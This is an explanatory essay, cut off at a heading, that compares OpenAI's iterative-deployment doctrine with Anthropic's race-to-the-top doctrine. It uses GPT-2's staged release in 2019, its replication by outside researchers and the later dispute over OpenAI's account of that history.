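# Iterative deployment and the race to the top: what OpenAI and Anthropic concluded from holding models back

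## The two doctrines and how a lesson from withholding can be tested

OpenAI and Anthropic are rival American companies that build large language models, the systems behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Both warn that AI could do irreversible harm, but each has a theory of why it should keep building frontier models, which are models at or near the highest capability of their time. OpenAI's theory is iterative deployment, and Anthropic's is the race to the top. Each company also cites an early example of its own restraint when explaining its approach. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and Anthropic kept the first Claude from the public in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared.

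Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined OpenAI in 2016 and became its vice president for research. According to Perrigo's TIME magazine profile *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned in late 2020 and founded Anthropic in early 2021, and seven more OpenAI employees soon followed. Amodei attributed the founders' choice to trust and shared values, and declined to say whether that meant they distrusted the people who stayed.

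### What each company believes

Iterative deployment is the claim that releasing successive models, and learning from how people use them, makes later models safer and gives society time to adapt. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this claim on a view of how AI progresses. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across the board, to arrive in a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. In that case, developers could learn little about the dangerous model from current ones, and could at best rehearse for it by treating each model with more caution than its abilities warranted. OpenAI gives this as its reason for the caution over GPT-2. It now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the last. On this view, the current model is the best guide to the next one, and its faults show up in real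 use.

The doctrine is still in force. According to a Chinese-language report, 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the company's strategy in these terms at a New York Times conference in November 2026 and added that contact with reality is the only known way to make the technology safe.

It matters a lot whether lessons carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI grants that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also acknowledges that some future model's risks may outweigh its benefits. In that case, it might test the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only tools the model made.

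The race to the top is the idea that a competitive company can lead others to improve their safety practices by adopting better ones first. Anthropic (2026), in a post on its safety policy, defines it as the opposite of a race to the bottom, in which each developer weakens its precautions because its rivals do. Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy its policy, and that such policies would then become industry standards or inform laws. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a commercial version of the idea when he told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to show "that a safer technology makes more money."

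Anthropic has a further reason for being at the frontier. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so a laboratory limited to small models could not do the research that matters. That is a reason to build frontier models, but the reason to sell them is financial. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3, released in 2024, had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and predicted that frontier models that year would cost around $1 billion. A company with such high costs needs customers, or investors who expect customers.

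The doctrines differ more than they seem to, because only Anthropic's depends on there being competitors. OpenAI's would make sense even for a company that had none, since users would still find faults in its models. But under both, the company should keep building and selling the most capable models it can make safe enough. Its investors would like that too, so the evidence for both doctrines needs close scrutiny.

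### Forms of release

"Releasing a model" can mean several things. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed systems to ones with every component open to download. Four forms of release are enough for the cases discussed here.

Withholding means choosing not to release a finished or nearly finished model to the public, temporarily or permanently, though the company's own staff may still use it. Staged release means releasing a model in steps, by size or by group of users, with a check between steps. Solaiman describes the intervals between steps as time to watch what malicious users do and to research possible harms. A leak can cut an interval short. In 2022 the company Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, intending to publish the model later, but the model leaked 12 days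 after the service opened.

With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers and people send it requests through a website or a programming interface. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, explains that this lets the developer vet users, watch what they do, shut out those who break the rules and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. Users can use the model without getting the information needed to rebuild it.

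Publishing the weights gives all of that up. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards. Websites that host the file can take it down, which hinders casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that no one can recall the copies already made. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, written for weights it published in 2025, concedes that the company cannot add protections or revoke access afterwards. Partial restrictions tend not to work either. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users could find substitutes for the missing code online.

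These forms can be combined. A developer can stage the publication of weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or it can stage a hosted service, opening it first to selected partners and later to any customer, which is called general availability. This difference limits how far lessons from one case apply to another. Published weights cannot be recalled, so the argument for delay is stronger for them than for a chatbot that the company can switch off. But even if the company switches off a hosted service, rivals have already seen what is possible and what people will pay for.

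### The prisoner's dilemma

That effect on rivals is why Amodei, talking to Perrigo, compared the decision on Claude to the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two companies each have a new model and must choose between restraint and release without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented. Higher is better, and the first number in each pair is Company A's payoff.

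| | Company B restrains | Company B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Company A releases** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by releasing. A therefore does better by releasing, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both release and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had restrained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition that the payoffs must rank, from highest to lowest, as defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone, which here are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The result requires only that each company prefers the outcomes in that order, so it can happen even if neither is reckless or greedy.

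Cooperation can hold if the game is repeated. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* of another, and that each company restrains until the other releases, then releases in every later round. Restraining throughout is worth 3/(1 − *p*) on average. Releasing now is worth 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 5 in this round and 1 in each later round. Restraint is worth at least as much when *p* is one half or more. A company that thinks the next model might settle the contest will put *p* low, and if *p* is below one half, releasing is worth more, as it is in a single round.

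*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a paper written at OpenAI, listed five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies easier. One is trust. The other four correspond closely to the four numbers in the table: large shared gains from cooperating (the 3), small losses for a company that cooperates alone (the 0), small gains for one that defects alone (the 5) and large shared losses if everyone defects (the 1). Anthropic's doctrine is in effect a plan to change these numbers. Amodei described the aim to Perrigo as an industry in which "there is no prisoner's dilemma." If customers and regulators punished a company for releasing alone, and this cut the 5 to 2, each company would do best to hold back if the other did, but it would still do best to release if the other released. Holding back would be the better choice in both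 cases only if the 0 also rose above 1.

There are reasons to be careful with the table. Askell and colleagues point out that the advantage of moving first may be weak or absent, since latecomers can learn from the leader's spending and mistakes, and where it is weak there is less reason to cut corners. They also define defection as failing to maintain an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, so a company could release a product and still cooperate. The dilemma therefore describes a release that comes before the precautions are ready, and determining whether a particular release did so takes evidence from outside the game. OpenAI's doctrine also implies that the payoffs themselves may be wrong, because if early release makes later models safer, the cell in which both companies release may not be the bad one.

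### Why one decision teaches little

To know whether it was right to withhold a model, a company needs to compare what happened with the counterfactual, what would have happened if it had released the model. Statisticians call the outcome with a treatment *Y*(1) and the outcome without it *Y*(0), and the effect of the decision is the difference between them. Only one of the two ever occurs. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) stresses that this is a logical limit and not merely a statistical one, so better records of the single case will not remove it. The usual remedy, as *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains, is to observe many units, some treated and some not. Medical researchers can do this with thousands of patients, but OpenAI could not do it with GPT-2, which was a single case.

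Competition makes the problem worse because AI companies affect one another. The standard method assumes that one unit's outcome does not depend on what happens to the others, as one patient's recovery usually does not depend on whether a stranger took the drug. When *N* units interact, each has 2^*N* potential outcomes. For two companies that is four, one for each cell of the payoff table, and only one of them happens. A company that held back while its rival released knows something about that outcome and has to guess at the other three, including the one where both held back.

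When a company withholds a model and no harm follows, the result fits two explanations equally well: the caution worked, or the model was never dangerous. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the model was dangerous, and that a dangerous model would have a 50% chance of causing visible harm within a year of release. If the company withholds the model, a year without harm leaves the chance that it was dangerous at 20%, because no harm would have occurred either way. If the company releases it and sees no harm for a year, that chance falls to about 11% (0.1 divided by 0.9).

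A company therefore learns more from releasing a model than from withholding it, and this part of OpenAI's case does not depend on a theory about the shape of progress. But on the same figures, there is a one in ten chance that the company learns of the harm by causing it, and if it has published the weights, it cannot take them back. A year without harm after release does not prove that a model is safe, either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, warns against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence that they are safe. That is slightly too strong, because the absence is some evidence of safety. How much depends on how likely the harm was to have appeared by then.

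### Four tests

A company can still learn something from a model it held back, but its own account of the lesson is not enough evidence that it did. Four tests help to distinguish a lesson from a rationalisation, and they apply to both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a doctrine fails them, the claim that the company learned it from experience fails too, though the doctrine may still be true on other grounds.

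A conclusion passes the outcome test only if the company would have reached a different one had the case turned out some other way. Suppose a company withholds a model, sees no harm, and concludes that its fears were overblown and it should release sooner. If a rival had instead released a similar model and harm had followed, the company might have concluded that holding back alone is futile and it should still release sooner. In that case, the decision to release sooner didn't depend on which of these outcomes occurred.

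The counterfactual test is whether there is evidence about what would have happened if the company had not held the model back. Nobody can observe this directly, but there are partial substitutes. Another developer may have released a comparable model at about the same time, the company may have released the withheld model later and measured what followed, or people inside the company may have written down predictions beforehand. An executive's feeling years later that the decision was right or wrong does not count as evidence.

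The timing test is whether the doctrine came before or after the experience. If the company already held the doctrine, it did not learn it from the experience, which at most confirmed it. Passing the test proves little, since people also make up justifications afterwards, so a failure is more informative. Dated documents can often settle which came first.

The constraint test is whether the doctrine forbids anything the company wants to do. Outsiders learn little when a company professes a principle that permits every profitable launch, because holding it requires no sacrifice. Giving up revenue or a lead over rivals can be a costly signal, an action that shows sincerity because an insincere actor would not take it. Promises about future models are weaker evidence than a cancelled launch, and a cancelled launch is evidence only if the company was able to go ahead and had a commercial reason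 to.

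## GPT-2 in 2019: a model released in stages

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and published only the smallest of its four versions. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages, using more than ten times the parameters and data of its predecessor, GPT. Given a few opening lines, GPT-2 could continue for a page or more in coherent English, but OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that it succeeded only about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water.

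In its announcement, OpenAI named four misuses that worried it: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing. People were already doing all of these by hand, but OpenAI feared that a model would make them cheap enough to do on a much larger scale. It therefore withheld the weights of the larger versions, the training code and the dataset, and released a small model and a technical paper.

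In its announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI described the decision to withhold the full model as an experiment and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today." The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which is often attributed to OpenAI. Biologists and computer security researchers had long argued about when to publish dangerous work, and OpenAI expected AI researchers to need norms of their own, so it wanted to start practising early. It had been willing to withhold research before GPT-2. Its Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future." Three of the seven people who wrote the announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic.

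### Four releases in nine months

| Date | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| 20 August 2019 | 774 million | A report on the project and a template agreement for sharing models |
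| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

(OpenAI's early posts give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

In its February post, OpenAI promised more discussion in six months but did not promise to release a larger model. In May, when it published the second version, it announced a plan to release bigger versions one at a time. It reasoned that the second version carried much less risk than the full model, and that many others could already train something as good. In August, OpenAI said it planned to publish the full model in a few months, unless a research partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version changed that.

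*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the project's main report, describes how OpenAI arranged between releases for four research groups to study the larger versions early. Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin examined how easily statistical methods could detect its output. Only Cornell and Middlebury had results in the November report.

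The partners weren't fully independent, because OpenAI's standard agreement required them to submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher and to get written approval. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access in a staged release, so that auditors wouldn't fear losing access if they shared unflattering results.

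### What the tests found

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her co-author Miles McCain first tested GPT-2's best output. They gave the model the opening of a New York Times article, picked the most readable continuations and asked people whether they found them credible. In one group of readers, 72% did, compared with 83% for genuine Times articles. This is a realistic test of how a propagandist might use the model as a drafting tool, but it overstates the quality of the model's typical output because a person discarded the worse drafts.

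Their second survey used stories that no human had edited and compared the three larger versions. Each version wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. Two hundred people per version then read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10, which averaged 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant, although 19 of the full model's 200 readers gave top marks on all three questions, against 14 for the 774-million version. Some readers suspected fake news, and one complained that the story described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but nobody suggested that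 a machine had written it.

In November, OpenAI said these scores made it more inclined to publish the full model, since the gain over the version already public seemed small. That reasoning relied heavily on one survey about one news story. Kreps and McCain also tested the versions one after another instead of assigning readers to them at random, so part of any gap could come from differences between the groups of readers. Comparing each version only with the one before it is also a flawed way to decide, because a developer that takes small enough steps can find every step minor and still arrive at a model it would have refused to publish at the start.

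OpenAI's simple detector, which used the frequency of words and word pairs, could tell text by the smallest version of GPT-2 from human text 88% of the time, but only 74% of the time for the full model (guessing would score 50%). A stronger detector, built from the language model RoBERTa, reached about 95% on the full model. Both fell short of the 99.9% minimum that OpenAI had estimated in August for a detector in real use.

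A detector that is 95% accurate is not accurate enough when few articles are machine-written. Suppose a website receives a million articles, 1% of them written by machines, and the detector is wrong about 5% of each kind. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written articles but also flags 49,500 human ones, so 84% of its alarms are false. At 99.9% accuracy, that share falls to about 9%. An adversary can make detection harder by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of texts. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a detector not trained on the new version's output dropped to 76%.

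The Middlebury researchers also used fine-tuning to test GPT-2's use for propaganda. They collected white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writings, trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each, and generated about 50 passages per copy from the same opening phrase. The passages mostly used their source's vocabulary, and software could mostly sort them by ideology, though the white supremacist copy at one point produced several lines hostile to Christianity. An existing detector missed most of the fine-tuned text, but it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so even a few flags among an account's many posts would be good grounds for suspicion. The experiment showed that an extremist group could make a propaganda generator this way. It did not measure whether anyone would find the output persuasive, or whether a group that already had plenty of human-written manifestos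 would need it.

Finally, OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, mostly with little technical understanding, but the discussion had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, which suggests that publicising the danger briefly increased interest in misuse. By November, OpenAI had seen discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no sign of anyone writing the code to do it.

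This search would have missed state-backed groups, which do not plan on public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. It could also detect misuse only of the smaller versions, because nobody outside a few institutions had OpenAI's full model. The 774-million-parameter version, the most informative of these, had been public for less than three months. Solaiman later wrote that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes several weeks, months or sometimes years.

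### How outsiders reproduced the model

OpenAI knew from the start that others could rebuild GPT-2, and said in February that its strategy would limit who did so at first and give people time to talk. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that an organisation could train the full model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

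A comparable model appeared after about three months. In May, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) presented Grover, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GPT-2's architecture. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had trained it on news articles in two weeks for $25,000, plus $10,000 to collect the data. Grover specialized in news and was not an exact copy of GPT-2, but anyone could try the full-size version on a website. The post *Testing The Limits of Grover The Neural Fake News Detector* likened it to a back door into the full GPT-2. The team published the weights of the smaller versions and shared those of the largest with more than 30 research groups that applied.

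Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, tried to make a direct copy of GPT-2 in April and May. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, according to his post *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. Google gave him the expensive computing time for free. In June, Leahy announced that he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking to OpenAI staff and other researchers, he decided against it. He still thought GPT-2 itself posed little danger, but he had come to believe that researchers should get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before someone built a dangerous model.

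The sacrifice was smaller than it looked because Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was poor. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. In his *Addendum*, Leahy reported a perplexity of 43.79 on a set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2, and 109.47 on a test of predicting the last words of passages, compared with 8.63. He doubted that his model wrote any better than the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had already released. The same hardware and the published paper weren't enough to reproduce GPT-2, because OpenAI had left out training details that turned out to matter.

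In late August, shortly after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy in *OpenGPT-2*, a step Leahy had decided against. The copy came close to the original on most of their tests. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience with language models. They adapted Grover's code and used about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google again provided. They argued that a delay protects people only if a model is hard to copy, and they had just shown that this one was not.

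OpenAI's delay worked best against the people least likely to do serious harm. Someone who could only download a finished model had to wait about six months, until the Brown release, so the last two months or so of OpenAI's own delay gained almost nothing. A government or a well-funded propaganda group could have trained its own model by May, possibly earlier, and Howard thought these were the most dangerous users. Solaiman and colleagues also concluded that staged release mainly affects people with low or middling skills and resources, the group whose forums showed talk of misuse but no action.

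OpenAI's own announcement probably helped others build a similar model sooner. As Howard pointed out, the hard part of a new technology is often showing that it can be done, and OpenAI had shown this while outlining its method. Saying nothing might have delayed them longer, but a major purpose of the announcement was to warn the public.

The wait for a full-size model lasted longer because other groups also held back. In its August post, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet publicly released a model of the full size. It took this as a sign that coordination was difficult but possible. The Brown release came within days. Such arrangements are fragile because a single group can end them by releasing its model. If six groups each have a 20% chance of publishing, and decide independently, the chance that all six hold back is about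 26%.

The cost of reproducing GPT-2 also keeps falling. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who in January 2026 trained a model that slightly outscored GPT-2 on a set of 22 evaluations. Training took three hours and cost about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for the original in 2019.

### The argument at the time

Many academic language researchers were scornful. According to Howard, they thought GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be keeping it secret to generate hype. He thought they were missing the point. GPT-2 was not very novel technically, but it stunned every layperson he had spoken to, and people had ignored researchers' earlier warnings about such models until they could see one at work.

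The best evidence for the charge of hype came from Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient that July, he complained that OpenAI had demonstrated its most capable model to journalists while researchers working on defences initially got a weaker one. That was a strange priority for a company worried about misuse. It doesn't prove that the worry was insincere, but OpenAI gave up too little by delaying the release to prove that it was sincere. The company had no language model on sale in 2019, so the delay lost it no customers. It lost some goodwill among researchers and gained a great deal of attention.

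Other critics said the danger was speculative. According to the encyclopedia article *GPT 2*, one objected that there was no evidence GPT-2 could do what OpenAI feared, and called the refusal to release it "malicious BS". Zellers argued more cautiously that propagandists need articles that stay on message, and that getting those out of GPT-2 or Grover still took a lot of human labour. But his own team also found that when Grover rewrote articles from propaganda websites, readers' average rating of their trustworthiness rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3.

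The argument over open research is the most interesting of these because it depends on a claim that could be tested. Hugh Zhang published an open letter in The Gradient's *Perspectives* section on 19 February, asking OpenAI to release the model. He compared it to Photoshop, which has done little damage to society because everyone knows that photographs can be faked. Zellers added a technical reason. Grover could identify its own articles with 92% accuracy after seeing 5,000 examples, while the best existing detector reached 73%. If a model is the best detector of its own text, withholding it makes that text harder for others to detect.

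OpenAI's results went against this. Its RoBERTa detector, which was not a text generator, beat detectors of similar size built from GPT-2. Researchers could also train a detector without the weights, because in May OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples of text for each combination of model and settings. But the samples did not help them study fine-tuning, which was the easiest way to defeat detectors. For that, researchers had to fine-tune the model themselves, which required the weights or an agreement like Middlebury's. So Zellers's argument holds for fine-tuned models, the hardest part of the problem, but not for detection in general.

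OpenAI had defenders too. In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, Eric Zelikman replied to Zhang that faking had never been easier and that people had never depended more on social media for the truth. Howard compared the situation to computer security, where someone who finds a flaw is expected to help others prepare before publishing the details. He did not want AI researchers to make a habit of exposing people to threats without notice. But he also worried that withholding the model would leave small organisations unable to defend themselves, and he concluded that he didn't know whether OpenAI should release it.

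Looking back in 2024, Jack Clark compared predicting AI's risks to trading in financial markets, where a person can be right about what will happen and badly wrong about when (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). He thought this was a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy in the present.

### What can be concluded from GPT-2

GPT-2 gives a rough idea of how long a delay lasts when a copy costs tens of thousands of dollars. A capable university team had a comparable model after about three months, and a full-size copy was free to download after about six. Unless the weights leak, a delay should last longer for frontier models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and which two students could not rebuild on donated hardware.

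There is less evidence on whether the caution was necessary. OpenAI later attributed it to a mistaken view of how AI would progress. Full-size weights were available from late August, and OpenAI had still seen no strong evidence of misuse in November, which gives some support to the view that an immediate release would have been harmless. But that period lasted only a couple of months and followed half a year of public warnings, and covert use by a government would not have shown up. Later evidence on AI-written propaganda comes from much stronger models, so it cannot establish what effect releasing GPT-2 in February 2019 would have had.

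The tests between stages also seem to have had little influence on the schedule. In August, OpenAI said that the research on human readers had made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it released one in the same post. By November, a partner had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2, and the best detector was well short of the accuracy OpenAI thought necessary, but OpenAI still released the full model. It had set no threshold in advance, so it is hard to say what result would have stopped it. OpenAI could fairly reply that stopping would have achieved little by then, because others had already released larger models. It also said it wanted to provide an example of a completed staged release. That is a reasonable aim for an exercise in publication norms, and several other groups did adopt similar precautions in 2019. But we can learn more from these releases about how to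 run a staged release than about whether its checks can stop it.

OpenAI either published the weights of each GPT-2 version or kept them from the public. It did not offer the public a hosted service, so we cannot tell from this case whether selling access to a hosted model would have been a safer way to learn from users.

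## How OpenAI came to cite GPT-2 as an argument for release

OpenAI chose hosted access for its next large language model, GPT-3. In June 2020 it announced an application programming interface (API) that let approved customers send text to the model and get text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that few organisations besides large companies could have used the weights. And hosted access made it easier to respond to misuse.

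In the same announcement, OpenAI compared the API with GPT-2. One of its main worries about GPT-2 had been malicious use, which is hard to prevent once anyone can download a model. So in 2020, OpenAI used GPT-2 to argue for keeping control of a model after releasing it. By March 2025, it was citing GPT-2 as an example of a kind of caution it had outgrown.

### Two meanings of "iterative deployment"

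OpenAI first released GPT-3 in a private beta with a limited number of users, and reviewed each customer's product before it could go live. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021, crediting better safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). Four months later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) described the company's approach as "continuous iteration". OpenAI would analyse a model's risks, start with a small number of users, try out new uses with a few customers, and apply what it learned before a larger launch. The first author, Miles Brundage, was a policy researcher who would later dispute the company's account of GPT-2. He and his colleagues wrote that deployment had taught them far more about misuse than research alone could have. They also wrote that the approach might not suit every AI system, and that some models would benefit more than others from study before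 release.

The phrase "iterative deployment" appears at least as early as September 2022, in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). OpenAI had first given DALL·E 2, which generates images from written descriptions, to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. In May, Jang's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) announced that up to 1,000 more people could join each week. In July the company began inviting a million people from the waiting list (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022), and in September it let anyone sign up. Here "iterative deployment" meant a staged release of one model to larger and larger groups of users, in which OpenAI improved the safeguards between stages.

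Two months later, OpenAI used the phrase differently. Under the heading "Iterative deployment", its post launching ChatGPT called the chatbot the latest step in OpenAI's deployment "of increasingly safe and useful AI systems". The steps were now successive models. A company can follow this version while releasing each new model to everyone on the first day, in which case it checks for problems only after the public has the model.

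OpenAI kept using both meanings. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company promised to release new systems "to a steadily broadening group of people" and argued that a company can learn only so much in a laboratory. It said it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, and that later models might need longer. But in a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) defined iterative deployment as "gradually putting increasingly capable AI into people's hands", a definition that leaves out how many people get each model at first.

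OpenAI made the long-term case for the doctrine in February 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and governments time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes are still fairly low. By releasing weaker systems first, developers could avoid having only one chance to get things right. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* summarised the idea by saying that it is easier to prepare with concrete AIs to think about than with imaginary ones.

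OpenAI treated this version of the doctrine as temporary, though it didn't say when it would end. It called the first AGI a point on a continuum, but thought that AI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. Even if the transition started slowly, OpenAI expected the final stages to go fast. It favored releasing early models partly because there might be less time to learn from later ones. OpenAI said that coordinating a slowdown at critical moments would probably be important, and that it would significantly change its plans for "continuous deployment" if the risks of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits.

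### The argument of March 2025

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI turned these ideas into an argument about whether AI progresses in a sudden jump (the discontinuous view) or through a series of increasingly useful systems (the continuous view). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Progress towards AGI is either discontinuous or continuous.
2. If it is discontinuous, developers can only practise for the decisive moment, by treating weak systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI did this with GPT-2.
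3. If it is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.
4. Progress is continuous.
5. Deployment therefore "aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI's evidence for the fourth step was that models had grown steadily more useful over the years. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, disagreed in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He named five OpenAI systems that each felt like a plausible break with what came before: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research tool Deep Research. Both sides relied largely on impressions. A record of steady growth can include sudden changes in what people can do with a model.

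The argument for release leads to the same conclusion without the GPT-2 example. The example adds a reason to distrust caution, because it ties OpenAI's best-known act of restraint to a view of progress that the company now rejects. Brundage objected to this connection.

### Brundage's reply

Brundage had by then left OpenAI, where he had been head of policy research and had taken part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2. In a reply on X, he praised most of the post but accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

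He argued that GPT-2's release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and many security experts had thanked the company for its caution. He said that none of this had rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

Brundage was more worried about how the new account would affect later decisions. He thought it put the burden of proof on people who raise concerns. The company would treat them as alarmists and keep shipping unless they produced "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers." He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. If he still worked at OpenAI, he wrote, he would be asking why the post was written that way and what the company hoped to achieve by dismissing caution so one-sidedly. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

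Brundage was defending his own work, but OpenAI's documents mostly support him on the history. In August 2019, OpenAI published lessons from the first six months along with the third version of GPT-2. That November, it called the process a test case that it hoped would help developers of future powerful models. In its 2024 comment to the US government, a year before the disputed post, OpenAI said it had tried a staged release because it didn't know whether GPT-2 would be useful for purposes such as phishing. It said it became confident enough to publish the full model after seeing no significant misuse. The comment makes the process sound more orderly than it was, since OpenAI had set no threshold for stopping. But it describes a company learning from deployment, and it doesn't suggest that the caution depended on expecting a jump.

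OpenAI's 2025 account is right that some of the caution was practice, because in 2019 the company wanted AI researchers to develop publication norms before they needed them. But practice makes at least as much sense if progress is continuous. A rehearsal with GPT-2 teaches more about how to release GPT-3 if each model is a good guide to the next than if GPT-3 is a discontinuous jump. Some people at OpenAI may have privately expected a jump, and that may have influenced them, but the 2025 post offers no evidence from 2019 that it did.

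OpenAI seems to have edited the passage soon after publishing it. In the version that Mowshowitz quoted, the company described a level of caution "disproportionate to their apparent power" and wrote that it "didn't release the model". In the later version, these phrases became "outsized caution" and "initially didn't release the model". Nolan quoted the word "outsized" as early as 7 March. Adding "initially" corrected the impression that OpenAI had never released GPT-2, but the company kept its claim about why it had waited.

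### OpenAI's answer on the burden of proof

OpenAI's best reply to Brundage's second complaint is in the same post. OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize", and that it looks for dangerous behaviour in secure test settings even when it can't observe it in the real world. It also allowed for restricted release when a model's risks outweigh its benefits, which it would not need to do if it demanded overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

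The post does not specify how much risk would lead to a restricted release. OpenAI set that threshold in its Preparedness Framework, its policy tying safeguards to measured levels of dangerous capability. In 2024, OpenAI said it would not deploy a model whose risk was "High" or "Critical" unless safeguards brought the risk down to "Medium". It revised the framework in April 2025, the month after the disputed post. According to Fortune (2025), the company would now consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

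A reasonable argument for such a clause is that if a dangerous model is already available, a second one may add little harm. OpenAI had used similar reasoning about the last version of GPT-2. But the clause also lets the least careful competitor loosen the limit for everyone else. This counts against the doctrine on the constraint test, because the limit weakens just when OpenAI would lose the most by keeping to it.

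Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be justifying in advance actions that might not meet its past safety standards. He thought OpenAI had not shown that its new standards were better. He also found it strange that the company would rely less on mathematical proofs of safety when it could use every tool available. This last criticism is a little unfair, since OpenAI had said only that it would not rely on theory alone.

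### Does continuity make release safe?

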